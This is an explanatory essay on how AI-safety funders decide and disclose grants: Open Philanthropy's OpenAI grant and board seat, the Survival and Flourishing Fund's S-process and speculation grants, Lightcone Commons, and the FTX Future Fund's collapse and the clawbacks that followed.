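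Another participant pointed out that research of this kind depends partly on luck, so extra money buys more attempts at an impressive result before the next fundraising. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI could, in theory, have drawn on the founders' pledges. This seems too confident, since Musk had promised in an email to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide" but gave less than $45 million. Nobody can say how much the grant changed OpenAI's pace, but it's hard to believe that a fifth of the nonprofit's donations made no difference.

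Critics also argued that the people who made the grant were too close to the people who received it. Open Philanthropy had itself disclosed these ties, and it counted "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage that would help them communicate. That is plausible, but such relationships can also lead a funder to trust a recipient too much. Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky's partner, later went to work at OpenAI while he was on its board, so for part of his time as a director he was overseeing the company that employed her. He has since disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through her. This doesn't show that he recommended the grant for personal gain, since she was not yet an employee when he recommended it.

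### What the board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It intended to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years, before any renewal.

Open Philanthropy may have carried out those reviews privately. In 2025 its page on the OpenAI grant still had only the original text from March 2017. But in April 2017 it published a follow-up on a grant about 1/25 the size, $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had used the money for research on AI safety. The follow-up has sections on the impact of Open Philanthropy's involvement and on lessons learned.

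Participants' later accounts are vague. Moskovitz was unsure what he could share "for legal reasons" and noted that it is hard to prove one director's influence on any board. He described Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Someone else in the discussion remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. This second-hand account can't be checked. Karnofsky, asked about the grant in an interview, described the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, but thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents.

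The public evidence supports only the conclusion that a person who cared about safety attended the meetings and raised the subject. He may have achieved much more, but nobody has publicly named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him.

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the three-year grant period ended. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates his resignation to the autumn of 2021, though Loeber could not establish the exact date, and gives the reason he cited as a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother launch Anthropic, a competitor. On 8 September that year, OpenAI (2021) had announced a new director, Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Good Ventures largely funded. Some have guessed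 that Karnofsky backed her as his successor, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have kept any formal right to a seat.

Some later critics thought the real mistake was giving up the board seat, since the seat had been the purpose of the grant. It is unclear how much keeping it would have helped. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and she left the board. She later alleged that he had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. After a law firm's review, OpenAI's next board stood by Altman. If Toner's account is even partly right, a director's influence depended on executives who could choose what to tell her. Open Philanthropy did not mention this dependence in its 2017 reasoning.

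The people named in the disclosure have remained important. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) first reported. He works there on its policy for managing the risks of more capable models. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and later advised the US government on AI safety. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Open Philanthropy guessed well about which laboratories and researchers would matter, but it's less clear that its grant contributed to their importance, because Christiano and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made it.

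### Why Open Philanthropy began to explain less

By the time Open Philanthropy published its page on the OpenAI grant, it no longer explained every grant it made. It said it wrote about this one in detail because of the grant's size and unusual structure.

The older practice came from GiveWell, whose advice to the public depended on readers being able to examine it. A post from that period, which Open Philanthropy kept on its website, openly describes the drawbacks. Staff sometimes negotiated the wording of a write-up with a grantee for weeks or months, and they always let organisations withdraw private information. A funder had once told them that it kept its reasoning to itself because the reasoning was not up to academic standards. GiveWell still thought the effort was worthwhile. Drafting a public explanation exposed errors in its thinking, and readers who doubted a claim could follow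 the footnotes until they understood it. Hardly anyone checked most of the claims, but being able to check any of them made people trust the work more.

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth write-up of most grants. For the rest, it linked to a standard explanation, *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*. Karnofsky then announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) that detailed write-ups would no longer be the default. Staff would also use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested completeness, and favor "openness" and "information sharing".

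The work involved in publishing was a large part of the reason. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk deserved funding, and many colleagues had also contributed time, yet the posts still gave only an outline. Programme officers had previously written a single document to recommend a grant internally and explain it publicly. Now other staff wrote the public version separately, which saved the programme officers time but made each publication extra work. Karnofsky also thought the benefits had shrunk. A general audience that could not see the full case sent few useful criticisms, and Open Philanthropy relied mostly on specialists for useful criticism.

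He also worried about harm to grantees, since an account of a policy group's plans could help its opponents anticipate them. On AI, he expected some people to see the organisation as alarmist and anti-technology and others to see it as obsessed with technology.

The farm animal welfare programme also used to publish grantees' applications with their permission, but staff found that applicants then wrote less frankly or had to prepare a second version for the public. The meat industry used the Guardian's published application for money to cover factory farming as evidence that the newspaper was biased. These problems are a better argument for secrecy than the staff time that publishing takes, because even if a richer organisation hired more writers, applicants would still be reluctant to admit weaknesses where their opponents could read them.

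Karnofsky's reliance on specialists is the weakest part of the case, at least for AI. In 2017 the field was small, and many of the people who knew it best were grantees, advisers or friends of Open Philanthropy, so they may have been less willing to object than outsiders who knew less. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked for the recipient of its largest AI grant.

### What a grant page contains now

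In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,610,178 to SeedAI, a group that works on AI policy. *SeedAI — General Support* describes the grant in one sentence, which gives the sum and mentions work on approaches to testing and evaluating AI. The OpenAI page had explained what Open Philanthropy hoped for, where it disagreed with the recipient, how it would judge success and which of the people involved lived together.

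Open Philanthropy had also stopped giving detailed reasons for its largest grants, not only for much smaller ones like the SeedAI grant, where less detail would be expected. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and the write-ups for 23 of them had a main text of one paragraph. By the time Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it described openness as one of several values "rather than the centerpiece of our identity". It recalled that it had once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and had written about the possible downsides of new hires.

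Grilo asked for longer explanations of grants above $1 million or so. One commenter, who had seen some of the internal analyses and thought them pretty good, predicted that if Open Philanthropy published them, readers would find factual errors, accuse the staff of irresponsibility and demand replies. The commenter thought removing every error would not be worth the effort. Others answered that GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets, takes this kind of criticism and is more trusted as a result. It has also dropped programmes when its first estimates proved too optimistic. Nor had Open Philanthropy avoided disputes by staying silent, since people argued fiercely over its funding of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, before it had published even a paragraph about the purchase.

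The critics have the stronger argument, though GiveWell's example only partly applies. GiveWell needs to persuade the public, while Open Philanthropy mainly needed to persuade Moskovitz and Tuna, who could ask for any document they liked, so it had less to gain from publishing its reasons. The change most hurt outsiders who wanted to challenge a grant.

In July 2024, for example, a writer using the name defun questioned two grants for benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, including one of $1,045,620 to Princeton University. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun objected that the money went to professors who were building AI agents and so advancing the technology. Hoffman had made a similar complaint about OpenAI, but he could quote Open Philanthropy's reasons and reject favorable explanations of the grant that contradicted them, whereas defun had only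 a short description that didn't show whether anyone had considered the problem.

A later proposal, *Should Open Philanthropy have external grant reviewers*, suggested letting outside experts read the internal analyses under confidentiality agreements. This would protect grantees and might catch mistakes, but the public would have to trust the reviewers, whom Open Philanthropy would presumably choose. Conflicts of interest are easier to disclose, because Karnofsky's reasons for writing less apply mainly to long arguments and sensitive plans. The disclosure about his household took two sentences, which would fit on even the shortest grant page.

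## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: grants computed from several evaluators' judgements

At Coefficient Giving, two staff members are usually enough to recommend a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead recruits a panel of part-time evaluators for each round, collects their separate estimates of how much good each applicant would do with more money, and computes a set of grants from those estimates. An applicant can be funded even if only one evaluator is enthusiastic about it.

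### Jaan Tallinn's money and priorities

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided all the money in the 2025 grant round. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn was much more obscure than Elon Musk but had arguably done more than any other technology investor about the danger from AI. Tallinn also invests in AI companies. He led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, but told Semafor he had mixed feelings about it because another competitor might speed up development.

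Tallinn publishes his priorities for applicants, so they have some notice of what he wants, although the evaluators have to interpret it. Several of the priorities would restrict AI through data centre certification, speed limits on development, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with veto power, and off-switches. Others aim to put AI to good use or keep it under control, such as AI tools that assist human intelligence, healthcare technology, and controls built into hardware.

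In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, far above its earlier estimate of $10–20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About 86 percent went to organisations that work on AI, though the share could be anywhere from 82 to 89 percent depending on how one counts groups that also do other things. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and the rest went to other causes, including forecasting, fertility and longevity.

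### From estimates to grants

The S in S-process stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders first agree on four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn invited people he thought would do the job well, then picked the final panel using rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted a range of views and a mix of new and returning members.

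The evaluators look through the applications and declare any conflicts of interest. For each applicant they want to consider, they enter a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. In 2021 they set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the total the applicant could usefully spend, and the shape of the decline in between. The curve slopes downward because a sensible organisation spends its first money on its most important work.

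Over several meetings the evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves. The software shows where they disagree most, and they vote on which disagreements to discuss. They don't have to reach a consensus. Meanwhile Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, which show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

The software then simulates the spending. In the 2021 version, the simulated evaluators took turns, each giving $1,000 at a time to the applicant that evaluator thought would use the next dollar best, after counting what the others had already given. Evaluators could also leave money for a later round. Afterwards, Tallinn can adjust the amounts and make grants that the process did not recommend.

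Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $30,000 to give away in blocks of $10,000. A laboratory, a think tank and a training course have applied. The evaluators have scored each successive block as follows.

| Evaluator and applicant | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana, think tank | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ana, course | 0 | 0 | 0 |
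| Ben, laboratory | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben, think tank | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, course | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Ana goes first and gives a block to the laboratory, which she scores at 10. Ben gives his first block to the course, which he also scores at 10. Ana now values a second block for the laboratory at 8 and a first block for the think tank at 9, so she funds the think tank. Ben funds the course again (9). Ana returns to the laboratory (8), and Ben gives his last block to the course (8). The course ends up with $30,000, even though Ana thinks it is worthless, while the laboratory gets $20,000 and the think tank gets $10,000.

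If the two had averaged their scores and funded the six best blocks, the laboratory would have received $30,000, the think tank $20,000 and the course only $10,000. Discussion could produce the same totals. If Ana convinced Ben that the course could use only $10,000 well, and he cut his scores for its second and third blocks to 4 and 2, he would spend his other turns on the laboratory. Tallinn could also get this result without changing anyone's mind, by giving Ana $50,000 to direct and Ben $10,000.

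Ben also never pays for the laboratory, though he likes it, because Ana funds it first. An evaluator with unusual tastes can therefore spend nearly everything on favourites and leave popular applicants to the others. This helps unusual projects, but it may tempt evaluators to understate their interest in groups they expect someone else to fund.

The curves also give applicants a reason to ask for a lot. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the most an applicant can use, the 500,000th dollar has half the value of the first for an applicant that can use $1 million, but has no value for one that can use only $500,000.

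Many grants in 2025 depended on a few enthusiastic evaluators. Six evaluators served on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. Evaluators could fund applicants from any track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, was awarded $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came through the three freedom evaluators. At least two evaluators publicly objected to funding the company Ovelle Bio, which still received $667,000.

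To balance this, the fund added a simulated evaluator that uses the average of all the evaluators' curves. Its allocations came to $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. They included most of FAR.AI's $919,000, which suggests that many evaluators liked the group moderately and few put it first.

### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for some applicants. About 40 people, whom the fund calls speculators, can therefore approve grants sooner from budgets of their own, typically $400,000 each, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Their combined budget was about $20 million in early 2025, all from Tallinn. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined early, started with $200,000 to give to charities "in any way I see fit", as Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*

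The next round's evaluators in effect judge the speculators' grants. In the fund's own example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 recommends $50,000 for an institute, which leaves $150,000. The software then uses the evaluators' curves to calculate that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the best dollar in the round. If Tallinn has decided to replenish budgets at three times this value, the speculator gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000 to direct, none of which is the speculator's own money. If a speculator is also an evaluator, the software leaves that person's curves out of this calculation.

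This arrangement rewards speculators for finding good projects early, and shrinks the budgets of those with poor records without anyone having to dismiss them. It also rewards them for guessing what the panel will like. This matters more because the grants are used not only for emergencies but also as the normal way into the main round. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Evaluators can add others but rarely do, so a project that an evaluator might have rated highly can fail because no speculator backed it.

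A recipient keeps a speculation grant even if the panel later recommends a smaller sum. In 2025 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 from speculators and kept all of it, although the panel recommended only $85,000.

### What the fund publishes and how it handles conflicts

For each grant it lists, the fund publishes the donor, recipient and amount, along with how much came from each track, how much speculators had already approved and how much depends on matching donations. It marks grants that an evaluator publicly opposed. It also names the evaluators who agree to be named, nine of the twelve in 2025.

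Unusually, the fund also publishes the additional grants it would have made with a larger budget. METR, a third-party evaluator of AI models, would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger and $1,210,000 if it had been $15 million larger (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). Other donors can use these figures to find groups that the panel thought still needed money.

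The fund doesn't publish the curves, the evaluators' notes or the applications it turned down. An outsider can see that the freedom evaluators supported MIRI, but not why or which of the three did. Evaluators may publish their own scores if they protect applicants' privacy and their colleagues' anonymity, so whether any reasons become public depends on individual evaluators. The fund also asks evaluators to give some feedback to the groups they assess, which helps applicants but doesn't let anyone else compare refusals.

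Evaluators often know applicants personally or work for them. In 2021 the panel voted on each declared conflict. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and has served on the panel four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core of the process has not changed since then.

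The rule stops evaluators from funding their own employers, but it does less to stop those employers from getting grants, because a single other evaluator can fund them. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was on the main track in 2025, when MIRI got nearly all its money from the freedom track. That is what one would expect if Soares stepped aside, but the fund doesn't publish who stepped aside from which decisions. Readers can look up Soares's job, but not the jobs of the three anonymous evaluators, one of whom was on the freedom track.

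Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, can decline to handle a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. In 2026 it began asking other organisations for advice on risky grants, and a panel of nine was asked about 30 to 35 proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of the four received grants in the 2025 round, so they were judging groups that might compete with them for money.

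The evaluators and speculators usually learn how many organisations were for and against a grant, but only the company's staff and the funders see who said what. The company at first described the panel to them as able to approve or veto grants, and later attributed this to internal confusion. An advisory panel is a reasonable precaution for grants that could backfire. But because five members are unnamed and every opinion is private, an applicant who loses a grant at this stage can't tell whether a rival advised against it.

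### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who helped to develop the S-process, launched a version of it for many donors. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone had earlier lost its Open Philanthropy funding and received $1,311,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) argued that most philanthropists fail to give large sums away well because applicants oversell themselves and good evaluators are hard to recruit. The stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to bring new donors, and Mowshowitz hoped the platform would be ready for them.

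Donors can rank projects themselves, defer to evaluators, or do some of each. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. This partly solves the problem Ben illustrated, because a donor can't leave a popular project entirely to others who rank it as highly.

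The platform charges donors 3 percent, and evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct. An evaluator whom donors trust with $5 million earns $100,000. This pays for serious work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to appeal to rich donors. Donors, unlike the public, can see nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, so the platform is much more open to them than to applicants or critics.

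Habryka also dropped several features of the older process. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant first, evaluators can ignore fields they know little about, and rounds are meant to happen every three months. Nobody can veto a grant that another donor wants to make, although Habryka can refuse to process one through Lightcone's legal entities.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other donors matched it, and Moskovitz's $5 million or so covered half of that. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which also focuses on AI risk, offered about $2 million each. At the launch, Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report about them on its website, *The commons without the tragedy*.

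### Does the method spread power?

The S-process spreads judgement about which projects deserve money among several evaluators. Tallinn's grants have gone to AI safety, longevity research and advocacy for the legal rights of rivers, and a committee that needed consensus would probably not have approved all of them. In 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own specialist evaluators and an expected $2–4 million.

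Control over the money is much more concentrated. Tallinn has the final say on who evaluates and what he pays, and his curves affect how much each evaluator directs. The fund planned to give the freedom and fairness tracks $2–4 million each in 2025, and each track had three evaluators. The freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million and the fairness evaluators $1.8 million. The fairness evaluators may have found less to fund, but Tallinn's own preferences probably explain much of the gap.

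The evaluators also come from a fairly small circle. Five of the nine named in 2025 were also publicly listed as speculators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists three of the nine among that year's evaluators. Four of the first seven evaluators Lightcone Commons named were speculators too, including Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another, Caleb Parikh, managed both funds contributing to the round.

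Familiarity with a field helps evaluators recognise weak work quickly, but it probably counts for more as they run short of time. The 2026 panel faced over 200 applications, and each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the whole round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than that, already knew many of the applicants and still felt "starved for time". Such time pressure puts groups that nobody on the panel has heard of at a disadvantage.

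Another evaluator from that round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the process was slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators. The evaluator called the grants "moderately good" and thought they probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz, apparently referring to this post, accepted its specific criticisms but still thought well of the process overall.

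Including a few evaluators who disagree with effective altruism doesn't necessarily change where the money goes. Mowshowitz is not an effective altruist and disagrees deeply with the movement, and the fund has no formal connection to it. Yet in the round he joined in 2021, most of the $9.6 million went to organisations that used effective altruist branding in their applications. This may be partly because evaluators found too few other applicants they wanted to fund.

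Adding donors would spread power further than adding evaluators, because a group that Tallinn's panel rejected could then apply to another donor with different advisers. So far the new money has come largely from existing major donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz offered about $15 million of the roughly $24 million first promised to Lightcone Commons.

The fund tries to bring in other donors through matching pledges, which made up $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations. Applicants who agree to take some of their money this way get a boost in the simulation. MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of its award only by raising the same amount from others before the end of 2025.

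## The FTX Future Fund: promised grants that could not be paid or had to be returned

In February 2022 the new FTX Future Fund set out to involve far more people in choosing grants than Tallinn's panels had. The fund belonged to the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance intending to give his fortune away. FTX was bankrupt less than nine months later. Many grantees never received the money the fund had promised them, and some had to repay grants they had already spent.

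### The launch and the first grants

At its launch, the FTX Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. Nick Beckstead, who came from Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a team of three that included Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Their interests included the safe development of AI, pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism itself.

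The team wanted to find ways for a few staff to give away large sums quickly. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund supported 69 of them. It also gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours.

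The fund kept its list of regrantors private. Defenders of this policy expected that a public list would overwhelm regrantors with requests and flattery, and let applicants tailor proposals to one regrantor's known tastes. But the secrecy also meant that applicants outside the regrantors' social circles had no way to find them, and that outsiders could not check for favouritism, which they can do with Manifund's regrantors.

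By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to a summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. AI accounted for 76 of them, 60 of which regrantors had chosen, but only about $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. Fortune (2022) put the fund's total awards at $160 million by 1 September, and the AI total had probably grown to about $32 million by then.

One of the largest grants was $15 million to Longview. Fortune pointed out that Longview's website listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Two of the four people on the fund's team therefore had a conflict of interest.

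### The collapse

On 10 November 2022 the fund's whole team resigned in an open letter, saying they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for the fund. They were also "devastated" that it would apparently be unable to honour many committed grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. It had misused its customers' money, and Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for the fraud (Fortune, 2024).

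Grantees got a quick warning from the letter, but after the team left, hardly anyone remained to tell individual grantees what would happen to their money. The outcome depended largely on whether the fund had announced the grant, signed an agreement or paid the money.

The fund announced grants by listing a name and a sum on its website, but the recipient might not have accepted the money. According to Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, the research organisation MITRE turned down $485,000 for work on bioweapon security and had to ask the fund to take the grant off its site. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, had disappeared from the list without explanation after the end of August. When FTX collapsed, groups whose grants had been announced but not paid lost money they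 had hoped for, but they owed nothing.

A signed grant was a promise to pay, often in instalments. Grantees might have a legal claim to the unpaid part, but only against a bankrupt donor and alongside customers who had lost billions. Many had already hired staff or made plans around the money. A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg News that about $90 million of its promises would never be paid, which was probably about half of what it had committed. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to leave his course when his FTX funding fell through, according to a news report copied at Longterm Wiki.

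The bankruptcy estate could ask grantees to return money they had already received. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, had received $350,000 in August and decided not to spend it for the time being. It had already spent an earlier $25,000, which had come from North Dimension Inc. rather than from the foundation. North Dimension was one of more than 130 companies in the FTX bankruptcy, so the estate could try to recover payments that North Dimension had made.

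Few grantees would have thought to ask which company was paying them. University administrators did ask the fund for its full legal name and proof of its charitable status. One wanted "some sort of verification of the Foundation's legal existence", but the administrators needed this for their records and do not seem to have suspected anything.

### Why honest recipients can owe money

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's demand for the return of money that the company paid out before its bankruptcy. The estate collects what the company still owns or can recover and divides it among the company's creditors. US bankruptcy law lets the estate pursue payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and some state laws cover older payments. The estate can pursue payments that the company made to cheat its creditors, as well as payments it made while insolvent if it did not get roughly equal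 value in return.

A dealer who honestly sold FTX $10,000 worth of laptops could normally keep the money, because FTX got the laptops. A charity that received a $10,000 gift gave FTX nothing in exchange, so its honesty is not usually a defence, even if it has already spent the money. In 1998 Congress protected some charitable gifts from clawbacks, but only gifts from individuals who did not intend to defraud creditors.

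Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure had received FTX grants, thinks bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" here. He says several judges who ruled against nonprofits have called for changes to the law. Another participant in the same online discussion doubted that small changes would help, because FTX had made all its payments to Lightcone within about seven months. The participant argued that a look-back period short enough to protect those payments would encourage owners of failing companies to give money to their favourite charities while they still could. The participant added that Lightcone had got some use from the money, whereas FTX's customers had got nothing.

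This is a good argument for making charities return money they still have. It is less persuasive when they have spent it, because repayment then takes money from their later work and from donors who had nothing to do with FTX. But the customers had done nothing wrong either, and most of them had not chosen to support these charities.

### What the charities repaid

Among effective altruist groups whose settlements are public, Effective Ventures repaid the most. Its two linked charities, one British and one American, housed projects including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In late 2023, its *EV updates* announced that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503.16 of this, according to a Charity Commission report quoted in *Habryka's Quick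 takes*, leaving about $22.5 million for the American charity.

Effective Ventures said that all the money for the settlement had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to that use. Its projects could therefore promise new donors that their gifts would not go to the estate. Smaller groups that had received FTX money through the American charity may have benefited too. When the estate asked the court to approve that settlement, it said that suing many of these groups would have cost too much to be worthwhile.

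GiveWell received $1.5 million in FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and sent it to its recommended charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less costs. In May 2024, GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, so in effect the money came from its other donors. The repayment protected the charities it had supported from any demand for that money.

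Lightcone had more trouble because it had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million on its offices, LessWrong and a forum for alignment research. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000, which he described as a large fraction of Lightcone's assets. The estate rejected this without a counter-offer and sued in 2024 for about $5 million.

The extra $1 million was a deposit on a hotel that Lightcone was buying in Berkeley. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the estate called it an unpaid loan. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the deposit and that it was still with the company handling the sale. The purchase closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. When the company tried to return the deposit, nobody at FTX answered.

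The estate also complained that the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that housed Lightcone, had ignored its messages for months. Habryka admitted leaving some unanswered. Every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, but he later thought this advice was "kind of a mistake".

Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that Lightcone and the FTX estate settled for $1.7 million, about 43 percent of the grants. Legal fees took about another 15 percent, which would be about $600,000, and the dispute took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Lightcone still owed much less than the estate had claimed, so fighting the suit probably saved it money.

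In October 2023 the estate also asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to get information from the Center for AI Safety about at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent the centre, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that FTX made the payments between May and September 2022, and that the estate said the centre had rejected its earlier request. It's unclear how the matter ended. The centre had another large source of money in Good Ventures.

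Stanford University told Fortune (2023) that it would return its FTX gifts, which were largely for pandemic research, "in their entirety". BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds after settlement talks.

Most other grantees had to wait until November 2024, when the two-year deadline for clawback suits passed. Morris James (2023), a Delaware law firm, warned in a note added to an earlier article that the estate had begun filing a wave of suits early that month. After the deadline, US recipients were probably safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not agreed to extend the time limit, according to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand thought he might have to wait six years under local law, though he doubted that the estate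 would hire lawyers there over a small grant. Another recipient waited until the deadline had passed, then gave the whole grant to global health and poverty charities.

By then it was clear that the charities' repayments would make little difference to FTX's customers. In October 2024, Fortune reported, a court approved a plan to repay the customers in full, which was possible partly because the estate had sold FTX's shares in Anthropic at a large profit. The estate had returned more than $5 billion by 2026, compared with the tens of millions that came from charities whose settlements are public.

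But "in full" meant the value of customers' holdings when FTX failed, and cryptocurrency prices had since risen a great deal. One group of investors still claims more than $500 million in losses, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million*. In 2023 the estate could not know how much it would recover, so it had good reason to pursue the charities.

### Emergency support from other funders

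Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees whose work fell within its programmes on long-term risks. It would consider grantees who had never been paid and those who wanted to set aside FTX money to return it, but it warned the second group not to assume it would fund them. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 to grantees in urgent need. These offers helped people whose work Open Philanthropy already wanted to support or whose needs were small, but neither organisation promised to replace the Future Fund's grants. The offers also left the field more dependent on Good Ventures.

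In 2023 Habryka asked both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to help Lightcone repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to provide any for that purpose, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing liabilities.

Tallinn and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund later provided the $1.7 million for the settlement, mostly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn would pay only half of what his evaluators recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations. The terms were generous, since the other $410,000 was effectively a gift and Lightcone would owe nothing if the evaluators stopped recommending it. But money intended for Lightcone's future work would pay for work it had finished in 2022.

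### What the movement's leaders knew

Bankman-Fried had known MacAskill since his student days. Over lunch, MacAskill suggested that Bankman-Fried could do more good by earning a lot and donating most of it than by working on animal welfare, according to a New York Times story carried by Khaleej Times. About a decade later, MacAskill was helping to give away Bankman-Fried's money, and critics asked what he and other leaders had learned about Bankman-Fried in between.

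In March 2023 Time magazine reported that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried at Alameda Research, his trading firm, had warned several of the movement's leaders about him, starting in 2018. They alleged that he was dishonest and refused to follow ordinary business practices. Time named MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky among those who had heard such concerns. None of the former colleagues said they had foreseen a fraud on this scale. MacAskill declined to share his recollections while an independent investigation was under way.

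Effective Ventures had commissioned that investigation from the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including its trustees and the leaders of its projects, knew about the criminal fraud. Effective Ventures published this conclusion but no other details. It said that publishing more could reveal what people had told the investigators in confidence and could waive legal privileges, which protect communications with lawyers from disclosure in court.

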